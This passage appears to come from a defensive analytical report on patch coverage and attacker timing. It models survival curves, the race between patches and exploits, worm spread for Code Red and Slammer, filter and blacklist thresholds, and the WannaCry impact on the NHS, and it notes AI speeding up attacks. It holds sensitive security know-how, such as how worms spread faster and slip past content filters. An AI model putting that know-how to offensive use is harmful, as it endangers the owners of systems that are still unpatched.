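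### Systems that attackers entered before the patch

Patching a flaw does not remove an attacker who has already used it. In July 2023 Citrix disclosed a flaw in NetScaler, a device that companies use to manage network traffic and remote access. Two to three days later, attackers used the flaw in an automated campaign to install web shells on these devices. Web shells are small programs that let an attacker run commands later, and these remained after the devices were patched and restarted.

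NCC Group's *Approximately 2000 Citrix NetScalers backdoored in mass exploitation campaign* reports that its subsidiary Fox-IT scanned the internet and found 1,828 NetScalers that still had a web shell on 14 August. Of these, 1,248 had the patch, so any patching statistic would count them as protected. Fox-IT advised checking every device for signs of a break-in, regardless of when it was patched.

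Deployment speeds overstate protection even more when attackers can exploit a flaw before it is disclosed. Qualys describes a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR for which working exploits circulated 110 days before disclosure. Organisations took an average of 137 days after disclosure to patch it, so attackers had an average of 247 days to break in. The patch also did nothing about break-ins that had already happened.

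### When low coverage overstates the danger

Patching figures can also overstate the damage. On 21 July 2023, 31,127 NetScalers were vulnerable, and the campaign put web shells on 1,952 devices, or 6.3%. But the other 94% may have escaped by chance, and another attacker could still have used the same flaw against them. Fox-IT could not explain why the attackers had hit some devices and not others. Canada, Russia and the United States each had thousands of vulnerable devices and almost no web shells.

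Some unpatched systems may be safe because they are switched off, out of the attacker's reach, or protected by another defence, such as a filter. Nappa and colleagues stress that their survival curves measure opportunities for attack, not successful attacks, because antivirus software or the operating system's own protections may stop an exploit. They also could not tell from their data when someone had uninstalled a program, so they counted some computers as vulnerable after the program was gone, though they thought this made little difference.

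Qualys reports that when it tested flaws rated as highly exploitable, only a fraction posed a real risk once it accounted for other defences. The company promotes this kind of testing as part of its approach, but the finding is plausible because severity ratings describe a flaw in general and cannot account for one company's firewall.

Of the 100 invented systems in the earlier example, 60 are patched and 40 are not. Of the 40 unpatched systems, 25 are unreachable or permanently off, and 5 have a filter that works. Another 20 of the patched systems are also unreachable. These 45 systems aren't exposed, so they don't belong in the denominator, which leaves 55. Of those, 40 have the patch and 5 have the filter, so coverage is 82%, not 60%. An owner who removed only the unpatched systems that aren't exposed would get 87%.

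These corrections need evidence for each system. An attacker who has taken over one computer in an office may easily reach a server there that outsiders cannot. A laptop that is off during the count will still be unpatched when its owner returns from holiday and turns it on. "Unreachable" describes only one route at one time, so the owner has to check again when the network changes.

### What an honest figure has to state

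A coverage figure needs a share, a denominator, a date and a definition of "protected". Duebendorfer and Frei's full result includes all four. On 24 February 2009, three weeks after the release, 97% of the Chrome 1 browsers that visited Google that day were running the new version. Shortening this to "Chrome updates 97% of its users in three weeks" omits the denominator, so readers can't tell that dormant copies weren't counted.

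Reports of deployment speed should include an estimate of uninventoried systems in the denominator, or at least note that those systems are missing. They should also give the date of the count and the event from which time is measured. If attackers were active before the patch, a system should count as protected only once somebody has checked it for a break-in.

A time to fix should come with the share of cases still open. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) does this well, giving Verizon's 43-day median alongside the 26% of exploited flaws that organisations had fully fixed.

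## Which interval decides how many systems a fast attacker can reach?

Suppose an attacker strikes every exposed system at once, at time *T* after the threat becomes known. If there are *N* exposed systems and a share S(*T*) of them is still unprotected, the attacker can reach

*L* = *N* × S(*T*)

systems. Patches that owners install after *T* come too late to reduce *L*. Earlier work reduces it only by lowering the survival curve on that one day, so the interval that decides the loss depends on when the attack comes.

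The table uses the same invented population of 10,000 systems, whose patch came out on day 3 and reached half of them by day 30 and 95% by day 400. It shows how many systems an attacker could reach on four days, and how much three improvements would help. It assumes the number of unpatched systems has a constant half-life of 27 days until half are patched, and 111 days after that.

| Attack on (invented) | No improvement | Patch two days sooner | First half of rollout twice as fast | Second half twice as fast |
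|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 10,000 | 9,750 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Day 4 | 9,750 | 9,260 | 9,500 | 9,750 |
| Day 30 | 5,000 | 4,940 | 4,600 | 5,000 |
| Day 400 | 500 | 490 | 460 | 50 |

On day 2 no patch exists, so the attacker can reach every system. Only a shorter time to availability would help, and not by much, because few owners would install a patch on its first day. On day 4 an earlier patch and a faster start to the rollout both help a little, but the attacker still reaches more than nine systems in ten. By day 30 the speed of the early rollout matters most. By day 400 almost all of the loss depends on how quickly the last owners patch.

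### When real attacks come

Qualys compared the first known attack with the average repair time for its 52 well-documented flaws. Attackers had used 26 of them before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. For 88% of the 52, the average organisation took longer to repair the flaw than attackers took to start using it. A quicker rollout could have stopped some of the later attacks. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, when a patch had been out for more than two months, but the average organisation took 242 days to install it.

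*T* stands for a strike on everything, and the first known attack is usually much smaller. Attackers used the Follina flaw against chosen targets, such as Tibetan organisations, for a month before disclosure. After disclosure, Russian military intelligence used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets, and ransomware groups took it up later. Most victims of such a flaw may therefore be compromised after the patch, even though the first were compromised before it. Outsiders often can't reconstruct the order of events because software makers and coordinators seldom publish the dates, according to the review of earlier timeline research in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed* (2026).

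Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, estimated how much of the damage an earlier installation could have prevented. They collected 350 campaigns by 86 advanced hacking groups between 2008 and 2020 and replayed them against an imaginary company that ran five common Windows products, including Office and Flash Player. A campaign succeeded if it could exploit any version the company had installed at the time. A company that waited a month before each update had 4.9 times the odds of being compromised of one that updated immediately, and a company that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. (Odds grow faster than probabilities. Starting from a 14% chance, 4.9 times the odds is a chance of about 44%.)

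Between 14% and 33% of the campaigns would have succeeded even against a company that updated immediately, because no update was out in time. The estimate is a range because the dates were exact only to the month. When an attack and an update fell in the same month, Di Tizio and colleagues calculated the result once with the attack first and once with the update first. Their data end in January 2020. The share of campaigns that only an earlier defence could stop may have grown since then, as half of the flaws in Qualys' newer but small sample came under attack before disclosure.

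If a defender doesn't know when an attack will come and treats every day as equally likely, the expected loss is proportional to the area under the survival curve. Qualys measures this area in exposure-days (one vulnerable machine for one day). For Follina, the average organisation accumulated about 33,000 exposure-days. About 36% of them fell in the month before disclosure, 19% in the first 23 days after it, when technicians were patching fastest, and 44% later.

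### Lohn and Jackson's race between patches and exploits

Exploits don't appear on a fixed day either. To find out which kind of automation would help defenders most, Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, built a model that includes the time attackers need to write exploits. The model combines three delays, each with a curve fitted to older measurements.

**Writing the patch.** About 78% of flaws already have a patch when they become public. The model deals with the other 22%. The share of these that have a patch by day *t* is

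1 − e^(−(*t*/18.2)^0.57),

which reaches half around day 10. Because the exponent 0.57 is below 1, a patch becomes less likely to appear on any given day the longer the flaw has waited.

In Lohn and Jackson's model, the share of systems that have a patch *t* days after it becomes available is 1 − e^(−*t*/144), so about 1 in 144 of the remaining systems gets it each day. They chose this rate so that half of the systems have the patch after 100 days, a figure they took from Nappa and colleagues.

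A system is safe only after both delays have passed. If the patch comes out on day 10 and the owner takes 30 days to install it, the system is safe from day 40. To get the share still unprotected on day *t*, the model takes each possible release day τ, multiplies the chance *f*(τ) of a release on that day by the share of systems that install the patch in the days left, and adds up the results:

S(*t*) = 1 − ∫₀ᵗ *f*(τ) (1 − e^(−(*t*−τ)/144)) dτ.

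**Writing the exploit.** The share of flaws for which someone has written an exploit by day *t* is

*E*(*t*) = 0.135 × *t*^0.349 × e^(−0.00079*t*).

The formula estimates that about half of all flaws have an exploit by day 50 and 79% after a year. The data came from ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits, and a private exploit developer's delays were close to the same curve. The formula can't be right for long periods, because the share it gives starts to fall after about day 440, and exploits don't disappear once written.

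Multiplying the last two results gives the exploitable share, S(*t*) × *E*(*t*), which is the fraction of systems that lack the patch and face a working exploit. It peaks on day 55 at about 0.78 × 0.52, or 41%. After a year it is 8.5%, because about 11% of systems are still unpatched and exploits exist for 79% of flaws.

The 41% is an average over many flaws, about half of which have no exploit on day 55. If a flaw does have one, the attacker can reach the full 78%. The average is useful for planning research budgets, but it understates the danger from any flaw that attackers can already exploit.

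### What faster patches and faster rollouts change

Lohn and Jackson then shortened one delay at a time. Removing the patch-writing delay lowered the peak by about 13%, while a rollout five times as fast lowered it by about 25%. The contrast was much larger on day 100. They report that the faster rollout decreased exposure on that day by "400 percent", apparently meaning that exposure would be about four times as high without it.

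The table shows results from their formulas for several cases in which a flaw becomes public without a patch. The last two columns are for an attacker who has an exploit immediately, so they include every unpatched system.

| Change | Exploitable on day 100, exploits at the old pace | Reachable on day 4, exploit at once | Reachable on day 100, exploit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99% | 60% |
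| Patches written instantly | 31% | 97% | 50% |
| Rollout five times as fast | 10% | 97% | 15% |
| Both | 2% | 87% | 3% |

On day 100 the rollout clearly matters more. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly but owners kept installing patches at the old pace, attackers could reach 50% of systems on that day, compared with 37% if all three steps kept their old pace. Automating exploit writing and patch writing equally would help the attackers, because owners would still need to test and install each patch.

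On day 4, however, instant patches and the faster rollout help about equally, and neither helps much alone. Only a third of these flaws have a patch by then, so a faster rollout has few patches to distribute. Lohn and Jackson's advice to put rollout ahead of patch writing therefore holds best for attacks that come weeks after disclosure. Defenders need both improvements against an attacker who strikes within days. For the 78% of flaws whose patch is ready at disclosure, rollout is the only delay left to shorten.

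The gain from instant patches also assumes that attackers work independently of the defenders. But a patch can lead attackers to the flaw, as Lohn and Jackson point out. If attackers need four days to write an exploit from the patch, the attack comes four days after the patch, whether the maker took a week or an hour to write it. An earlier patch then brings the attack forward by the same amount, and the share of unprotected systems at *T* stays at 97%.

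### Real rollouts start faster and end more slowly

The exponential rollout is probably the weakest part of the model. A constant rate of 1/144 per day protects half of the systems by day 100, 90% by day 332 and 99% by day 663. The rate is also uncertain, since the 45-day median for all users in the same study by Nappa and colleagues would make it 1/65 per day, more than twice as fast.

Changing the rate doesn't repair the shape of the curve, as a comparison with Qualys' 2025 figures, counted from CISA's listing, shows.

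| Days | Still open, measured by Qualys | Constant rate of 1/144 | Constant rate that fits days 7 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 35.0% | 82% | 35% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 53% | 4.7% |
| 364 | 9.0% | 8.0% | under 0.001% |

Lohn and Jackson's rate is far too slow for the first month but happens to come close after a year. The faster rate fits the first month but would leave only a few thousand open records after a year, whereas Qualys counted about 47 million. The comparison makes the companies look somewhat faster than they were, since many patches were already available before CISA listed the flaw.

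After a year the two curves separate again. At 1/144 per day, coverage would reach 99% before the end of the second year, but at the proportional pace that Qualys measured in the last three months of the year, it would take nearly eight years. Any forecast of the last few per cent that relies on a single rate is therefore likely to be much too optimistic. An exponential curve is reasonable for the first days, as long as the rate comes from early data.

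### An attack four days after the patch

Suppose the attacker strikes all 10,000 systems four days after the patch comes out. At Lohn and Jackson's rate, 1 − e^(−4/144) = 2.7% of the systems have the patch, and the attacker can reach about 9,730. If the rollout is five times as fast, 13% have it and the attacker can reach about 8,700. The faster rollout reaches 99% of systems on day 133 instead of day 663, but it protects only about another tenth of them from this attack.

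The rollout would have to be 25 times as fast as in the model for half of the systems to have the patch on day 4, and 108 times as fast for 95% to have it. Releasing the patch four days earlier would raise the protected share only from 2.7% to 5.4%, a smaller gain than from the fivefold speedup.

Other starting figures give similar results. If half of the systems are patched after 45 days, 6% would have the patch on day 4. According to Verizon's 2024 report, organisations took 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws after a patch came out, and the median time until mass exploitation was detected was five days. If both counts start together and the same share of the remaining flaws is fixed each day, about 6% of the flaws had been fixed when mass exploitation was detected.

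Attackers have since become faster. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes AI as accelerating attacks "from months to hours". Six hours after the patch, the model's rollout has protected 0.2% of systems, and a rollout five times as fast has protected 0.9%. The slowest 5% of owners don't affect the loss at that point, because almost none of the other 95% have installed the patch either. When a very fast attacker wants as many systems as possible, the loss depends on the first hours or days of the survival curve.

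The calculation assumes, as Lohn and Jackson do, that exploits spread instantly once somebody has written them. If the attacker instead needs 30 days to work through the systems at an even pace, starting on day 4, owners keep patching during the attack. The attacker then finds 88% of systems unprotected on average at the slow rate, and 54% at the fast one. The fivefold speedup now saves about a third of all systems instead of a tenth. Slower attackers give the rollout more time to work, and most recorded campaigns have been slow or partial. The 2023 campaign against NetScaler devices, for example, put web shells on only about 6% of those that were vulnerable. (An attack that spreads by itself behaves differently again, since each infected system attacks others.)

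### When one open machine is enough

Some attackers don't need to reach many systems. A thief who wants one company's customer database may need only one vulnerable machine in its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says more generally that defenders must find and patch all flaws to guarantee security.

Suppose a company has 500 machines and each has a 1% chance of being unprotected, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open is

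1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%.

If a share *q* of machines is unprotected, the chance that a company with *n* machines has at least one unprotected machine is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is small, this is roughly 1 − e^(−*nq*), so it depends mainly on *nq*, the expected number of unprotected machines.

| Coverage | Open machines expected among 500 | Chance that at least one is open | Day the model's rollout gets there |
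|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | almost 100% | 332 |
| 99% | 5 | 99.3% | 663 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 39% | 995 |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 5% | 1,326 |

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the open machines but barely changes the attacker's chance of getting in. That chance falls below 50% only when fewer than about 0.14% of machines are open, and it falls to 5% when about 0.01% are open. The average organisation in Qualys' Follina data passed 95% coverage within a year, but it still had about 15 open machines, which would have been enough for an intruder to get in.

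For such an attacker, the fivefold speedup makes no difference on day 4, because the attacker gets in whether 97% or 87% of the 500 machines are open. The speedup matters much later, when the faster rollout would reach 99.9% of machines on day 199 instead of day 995, provided it didn't stall in the last few per cent as real rollouts do. The company's risk therefore depends on how long the rollout takes to reach the last machines, and time to deployment is almost no guide to it.

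The 99.3% figure depends on the open machines being spread at random. Suppose 20 companies have 500 machines each, and 100 machines in total are open, so coverage is 99%. If the open machines are spread at random, 19 or 20 of the companies are likely to have at least one. If all 100 belong to one neglectful company, the other 19 are safe from this flaw. Verizon's figures for edge devices suggest that real neglect tends to be clustered. An average across many companies can therefore overstate how exposed a careful company is and understate how exposed a careless one is.

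An attacker may also fail to get what they want from an open machine. If the exploit works on only one open machine in ten, the chance of entry in the example drops from 99.3% to 39%. The attacker may land on a laptop that has no route to the customer database, or somebody may notice the attempt. Lohn and Jackson include detection in a separate model of phishing, in which each deceptive email has about a 2.5% chance of triggering an alert and a single alert exposes the whole campaign.

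The same alert rate lowers an attacker's odds against the company with 500 machines. An attacker who tries one machine at a time, with a 2.5% chance of raising the alarm on each attempt, gets in unnoticed only about 28% of the time if the first alarm ends the attack. This protection depends on the alarm coming before the next attempt. If an automated attacker tries all 500 machines in a few seconds, the chance of getting in returns to 99.3%, because the alarm comes after the break-in.

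*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended identical machines at the same time, and a defender lost points if its services went down. Attackers showed no built-in advantage under these conditions, which casts doubt on the idea that they always have one because they need only one success. The contests deliberately left out slow rollouts, so defenders could protect a machine as soon as they had a repair. The result is therefore poor evidence about companies with thousands of machines, but it supports the view that much of the attackers' advantage comes from the delay between having a repair and running it everywhere.

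### Which interval to measure

The right interval follows from two facts about the attacker: when the strike comes, and how many systems it needs.

| Attacker | What decides the loss | Measure to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes before any defence exists | Whether a patch or mitigation can arrive sooner | Time to availability |
| Strikes soon after, wants many systems | The start of the survival curve | Share protected at *T* |
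| Strikes late, wants many systems | How quickly the slowest owners patch | Time to coverage |
| Needs one system in a large network | The very end of the curve, at any *T* after the patch | Number of systems still open |

Time to deployment doesn't appear in the last column because it describes the loss directly only if the attack comes around the day when half of the systems have the defence. For an attack on day 4, a time to deployment of 100 days mainly helps to estimate how few systems are protected so far. If the attacker needs only one machine, it doesn't help at all. A company worried about both fast attackers and attackers who need only one machine has to protect more systems in the first days of the rollout and also finish it.

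The rule applies to one strike through one flaw. In practice, attackers arrive over time, and the number working on a flaw changes. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models one case in which attackers keep arriving and attract others, and another in which a burst of interest fades. Average patching times can't capture either pattern. If interest fades quickly, the early part of the curve matters more than the area under it suggests. If attackers keep attracting others, the last machines to be patched become more dangerous the longer they stay open. New flaws also keep arriving. In an example in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), speeding up attack and defence fourfold left the typical backlog of open flaws unchanged but made successful exploits more frequent.

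The formula *N* × S(*T*) also gives every system the same weight. It would be more accurate to add up the value of the systems still open instead of counting them. This would usually make the late part of the curve look worse, because the servers, routers and industrial controllers that stay open longest are often the ones whose loss does the most damage.

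## How complete must coverage be when an attack spreads by itself?

A worm such as Code Red uses each machine it infects to attack others. The formula *N* × S(*T*) describes a single strike, so it doesn't measure how fast such an attack grows. Patching a machine also helps protect other owners, because a patched machine can't pass the worm on. How much it helps them depends on how the worm finds its targets.

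### The worm equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted an equation to the spread of Code Red, which picked its targets at random. Let *a* be the share of open (unprotected) machines that the worm has already infected. Let *K* be the number of machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when nearly all of them are still uninfected. Later, a share *a* of its hits lands on machines that already have the worm, so it infects only *K*(1 − *a*) new ones per hour. Over all infected machines, this gives

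d*a*/d*t* = *K* *a* (1 − *a*).

The solution is an S-shaped curve, *a*(*t*) = e^(*K*(*t*−*T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t*−*T*))), where *T* is here the time when half of the open machines are infected. Early on, 1 − *a* is close to 1, so the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / *K*.

*K* depends on how fast the worm searches and how many open machines there are to find. The older format of internet address allows 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. If an infected machine tries *r* random addresses per second and *N* of them belong to open machines, it finds

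*K* = *r* × *N* / 2^32

open machines per second. Now suppose owners have protected a share *c* of the machines before the outbreak. Only *N*(1 − *c*) are left to find, so the growth rate falls to *K*(1 − *c*). At 90% coverage the worm grows at a tenth of its former speed, and it can infect a tenth as many machines in the end.

The Code Red worm spread twice in 2001. On 19 July, *K* was about 1.8 per hour. When the worm became active again on 1 August, *K* was about 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in between. They inferred that share from the equation, so the episode is consistent with the (1 − *c*) rule but doesn't test it independently.

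### Slammer at 99% coverage

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft had released a patch. It infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90% of those that were vulnerable, within ten minutes. The worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, and an infected machine could send packets without waiting for replies, so only the capacity of its internet connection limited how fast it could search for new targets.

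Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put the doubling time in the first minute at 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. Their other figures don't quite match. They estimated that each infected machine infected about 7 others per minute, for which the equation gives a doubling time of 6 seconds. (They may have used 1/*K*, which is 8.6 seconds, and left out the factor ln 2.) Their average of 4,000 tries per second and 75,000 targets gives 10 seconds. The table uses 8.5 seconds as a reasonable middle value. It starts from one infected machine and shows how the equation would describe Slammer if owners had patched more machines beforehand.

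| Coverage before the outbreak | Machines still open | Doubling time | Time until half of the open machines are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 50% | 37,500 | 17 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| 90% | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 750 | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 99.9% | 75 | 2.4 hours | 15 hours |

At 99% coverage, the worm still doubles about every 14 minutes, or every 10 to 17 minutes with the other two estimates. The real worm slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic clogged the networks, an effect the equation does not include.

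The extra time matters because people can use it to block the worm before it infects most of the unprotected machines. Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour of its release, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. If everyone had blocked it after exactly one hour, it would still have infected nearly all of the 7,500 unprotected machines at 90% coverage, but only about 18 of the 750 at 99% coverage.

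Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a channel that carried little important traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) points out that if the worm had used the channel for web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

### When the spread dies out

In the equation so far, infected machines stay infected and keep searching. The growth rate *K*(1 − *c*) is then above zero at any coverage below 100%, and the worm eventually finds every open machine. Higher coverage slows the spread and limits the final loss, but no threshold below 100% stops the worm.

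A threshold appears once somebody cleans infected machines or cuts them off. If an infected machine keeps spreading the worm for a time *D* on average, it infects about *K*(1 − *c*)*D* others. The outbreak dies out if that number is below 1, which requires

*c* > 1 − 1/(*K* × *D*).

The next table gives the coverage needed for Code Red at 1.8 infections per hour and for Slammer at 4.9 per minute, the rate that matches a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

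| Average time an infected machine keeps spreading | Coverage needed, Code Red | Coverage needed, Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | None | None |
| 10 minutes | None | 98.0% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 99.7% |
| 1 day | 97.7% | 99.99% |

An organisation that takes a day to find and disconnect an infected machine could stop a slow worm with the patch coverage that good companies reach. To stop Slammer, it would need to have patched all but about one machine in 7,000.

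*Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) found the same kind of threshold for shared blacklists, which let every machine refuse traffic from addresses known to be infected. The blacklist stops the worm if each new victim is listed within 1/*K*, the average time a victim takes to infect one other machine. For Slammer, the paper's estimate of this limit is about 10 seconds. With coverage *c*, the limit rises to 1/(*K*(1 − *c*)), so at 99% coverage it would be about 17 minutes.

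Some defences filter what a machine sends out but leave the machine itself open to infection. Brumley and colleagues calculated that if a share α of machines has such a filter, the worm slows down by at most a factor of 1/(1 − α), so filters on 90% of machines slow it at most tenfold. The arithmetic is the same as for patches, but the worm still infects every machine in the end. Owners have little reason to pay for a filter, because it protects them no more than it protects owners without one.

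Owners can also patch during the outbreak. Shakkottai and Srikant's *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* models a worm like Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines, where a patch both removes the worm and closes the hole. In one case, a fixed number of servers handed out the patch, and each could do so 300 times as fast as an infected machine spread the worm. About 200,000 machines were infected after seven hours, and the outbreak lasted about 25 hours. When patched machines instead passed the patch on, twice as fast as the worm spread, infections peaked at around 1,000 and the outbreak ended after about five hours.

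This works only if the patch spreads faster than the worm. Otherwise, the number of infections again grows in proportion to the whole population. The model also assumes that the patch exists while few machines are infected and that computers accept it at once, which is optimistic for machines whose owners test patches first.

### How fast and how widely must filters act?

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, used simulations to estimate how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm and how much of the internet they would have to filter. Their basic case was modeled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered over 2^32 addresses and each infected machine trying 10 addresses per second. This gives a *K* of about 3 per hour, so the simulated worm spread somewhat faster than the real one.

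A worm that makes a few lucky hits early on spreads much faster than average. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of machines on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile. The researchers therefore ran each case at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile of the share of machines infected after 24 hours. They called a defence completely effective if that figure was at most 1%.

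In the first simulations every machine took part. Blacklisting worked only if each infected address was listed within 20 minutes, which matches 1/*K* for this worm. A content filter, which blocks any traffic containing a pattern typical of the worm, worked if it was active everywhere within two hours. Filtering can start later because one pattern blocks every copy of the worm, whereas a blacklist needs a new entry for each infected machine.

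The time available is inversely proportional to the worm's search speed. At 100 tries per second, blacklisting had to act within 3 minutes to limit infection to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. Elsewhere the paper gives the same 18 minutes for limiting infection to 1%. The worm equation supports the 10% figure. Starting from one machine and allowing for chance variation early in the spread, it gives about 19 minutes for 10% and 14 minutes for 1%. At 1,000 tries per second, content filtering had to act within about 2 minutes.

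Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They placed 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the internet from the day of the outbreak, which included 11,582 separately run networks. They then worked out which networks traffic between any two machines would cross. The table gives the results for a worm spreading at Code Red's original speed and content filters that start after two hours.

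| Who filters | Paths between machines that cross a filter | Machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | Under 1% |
| 75% of customer networks | 74.6% | Over 25% |
| 20 largest providers | 95.0% | A minority |
| 40 largest providers | 98.2% | Under 5% |

Forty large providers did far better than thousands of customer networks because traffic between other networks passes through them. Choosing the right participants therefore matters more than having many.

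Filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, even though they reacted in less than a second. A quicker reaction can't fix this, because the worm keeps spreading along paths without filters. Filters at these providers could hold infections to 1% only if the worm made fewer than about 30 infection attempts per second. With filters at half of the customer networks, the limit was 2 attempts per second, a fifth of Code Red's speed.

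The paper attributes the 18% to the 0.3% of paths that the 100 providers leave open, but that figure counts paths between networks. Between individual machines, 1.1% of paths stayed open. If these were spread evenly, the worm equation would predict that less than 2% of machines are infected in 24 hours, not 18%. The gap is probably due to clustering, because about two-thirds of the open paths connect machines inside the same network, where traffic doesn't pass through a filter at the border. Once the worm enters a large network with thousands of open machines, it can infect them from within.

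Reaction time also includes the time it takes to notice the worm. Shakkottai and Srikant estimated that defenders would have to monitor about 28,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines to notice a worm like Code Red within 1.4 hours.

### WannaCry and the English hospitals

WannaCry, a worm that locked computers and demanded a ransom, struck on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Microsoft had released a patch in March. On 17 March, 56 days before the attack, England's health service, the NHS, told its trusts, which run hospitals and other services, to install the patch, and it repeated the warning on 28 April. According to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, the worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts and infected 595 family doctors' practices. (The first version of the audit counted 81 trusts,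 as Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017) shows.)

The worm locked devices at only 34 of the 80 trusts. The other 46 reported disruption without being infected, for example because they shut down email as a precaution or lost access to records shared with an infected trust. Counting infected machines therefore understates the harm a worm does. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

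Time to availability was below zero for most of these machines, because more than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7 and Microsoft had released the patch for it before the attack. Most of the infected devices were unpatched Windows 7 machines. About 5% of the NHS's equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft released a patch only after the attack. Some of these XP systems were inside medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, that trusts couldn't update themselves. Patches alone could therefore have covered at most about 95% of the machines, and trusts would have had to isolate the rest.

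Nobody knows how high coverage was on the day of the attack, because the NHS had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed its alerts. Infected trusts tended to be large, with 23 of the 34 having more staff than the median trust. The National Audit Office notes that organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst hit, because the worm spread automatically through the Windows file-sharing system. A firewall that blocked this traffic from the internet would have kept the worm out of even an unpatched trust.

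Coverage had little to do with how the outbreak ended. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher activated a kill switch that the worm's makers had built in, and WannaCry stopped locking devices everywhere. In the simulations, this would be equivalent to a perfect filter on every path at once, less than a day after the start, but defenders can't count on attackers to build in a kill switch.

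### Attackers with a list of targets

In the Slammer example at 99% coverage, only 750 machines are open, so an infected machine searching at random needs about 5.7 million tries to find one, which takes 24 minutes at 4,000 tries per second. An attacker with an accurate list of open machines hits one on the first try, however many others have the patch. Higher coverage still shortens the list, but it no longer slows the worm. The loss is again close to *N* × S(*T*), as in a single strike on all systems at once.

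A worm that improves on random searching gains most at the start, when a random worm has few copies searching. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver simulated a worm that made 100 tries per second in a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines. It infected nearly all of them in just under an hour when it searched at random, and in about 15 minutes when it started with a list of 10,000 addresses and its copies avoided repeating each other's searches.

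A worm that carries a complete list of vulnerable machines spreads faster still. Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, simulated one with a million addresses that reached 95% of the machines in 510 milliseconds. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, points out that this result depends on finding machines with very fast connections to launch and distribute the worm. Even if the spread took a hundred times as long, it would take less than a minute, which is too fast for any human response.

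High coverage can still stop the spread when the attacker's list of targets is out of date. Suppose the list contains every machine that runs a certain program, patched or not, and each infected machine attacks ten others on it. At 95% coverage, each infected machine infects only half a machine on average, and the spread fades out. In this simple case, coverage must exceed 90% for that to happen. This threshold no longer applies if the attacker checks which machines are still vulnerable shortly before the strike. In 2002, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver already estimated that scanning all internet addresses would take about two hours on a fast connection.

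Brumley and colleagues tested defences against a version of the Slammer worm that carried a list of targets. Filters that took a minute to arrive and blacklists that took 30 seconds had little effect. The best single defence was randomising the layout of each computer's memory before the attack, which gave each attempt a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. This slowed the worm but did not stop it. Adding a filter after 30 seconds gave the best result, because randomisation had kept the number of infected machines much lower until then.

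### What has changed since 2003

Several assumptions behind these simulations no longer hold, and the changes don't all favour the same side.

The simulated worms guessed among 2^32 possible addresses. The newer address format has 2^128, so a random guess would almost never hit a machine that has only a new-style address. Most home and office computers also sit behind routers that refuse uninvited connections. Both changes make another worm like Slammer less likely on the open internet, but they do little to protect the machines inside an organisation once a worm gets in, as WannaCry did.

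Lists of reachable machines have become easy to obtain. Search engines such as Shodan keep up-to-date indexes of devices that answer on the internet, often with the software they run. Defenders planning for a fast attack now have to assume that the attacker already knows where the open machines are. AI agents that look for targets on their own would make such lists even easier to obtain.

Content filters have probably weakened more than any other defence since 2001. The two-hour limit for Code Red depends on a fixed pattern that every copy of the worm shares. Moore, Shannon and colleagues note that if each copy looked different, a content filter would be no better than a blacklist, which would cut the limit to 20 minutes. Much of today's traffic is also encrypted, so a provider's filter can't read it. Large cloud companies now exchange much of their traffic directly with the networks that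 serve their customers, so the 100 largest providers are probably on a smaller share of internet paths than they were in 2001.

The simulations stop after 24 hours, which the researchers considered a fair minimum for specialists to develop a cure and install it. AI can now shorten development, but after Code Red, installation alone took most owners more than two weeks.

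## Has AI sped up attackers more than defenders?

AI has sped up work on both sides. In August 2026, an attacker using AI agents went from studying a published patch to breaking into a first victim in less than four hours. That same year, software makers and researchers used AI to find thousands of security flaws. The attacker caused damage within a day, while most of the flaws that defenders found still have no patch. But attackers were already moving faster than patches before AI agents came into wide use.

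### Attacks came before patches even without AI agents

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, publishes an average time to exploit, counted from the patch.

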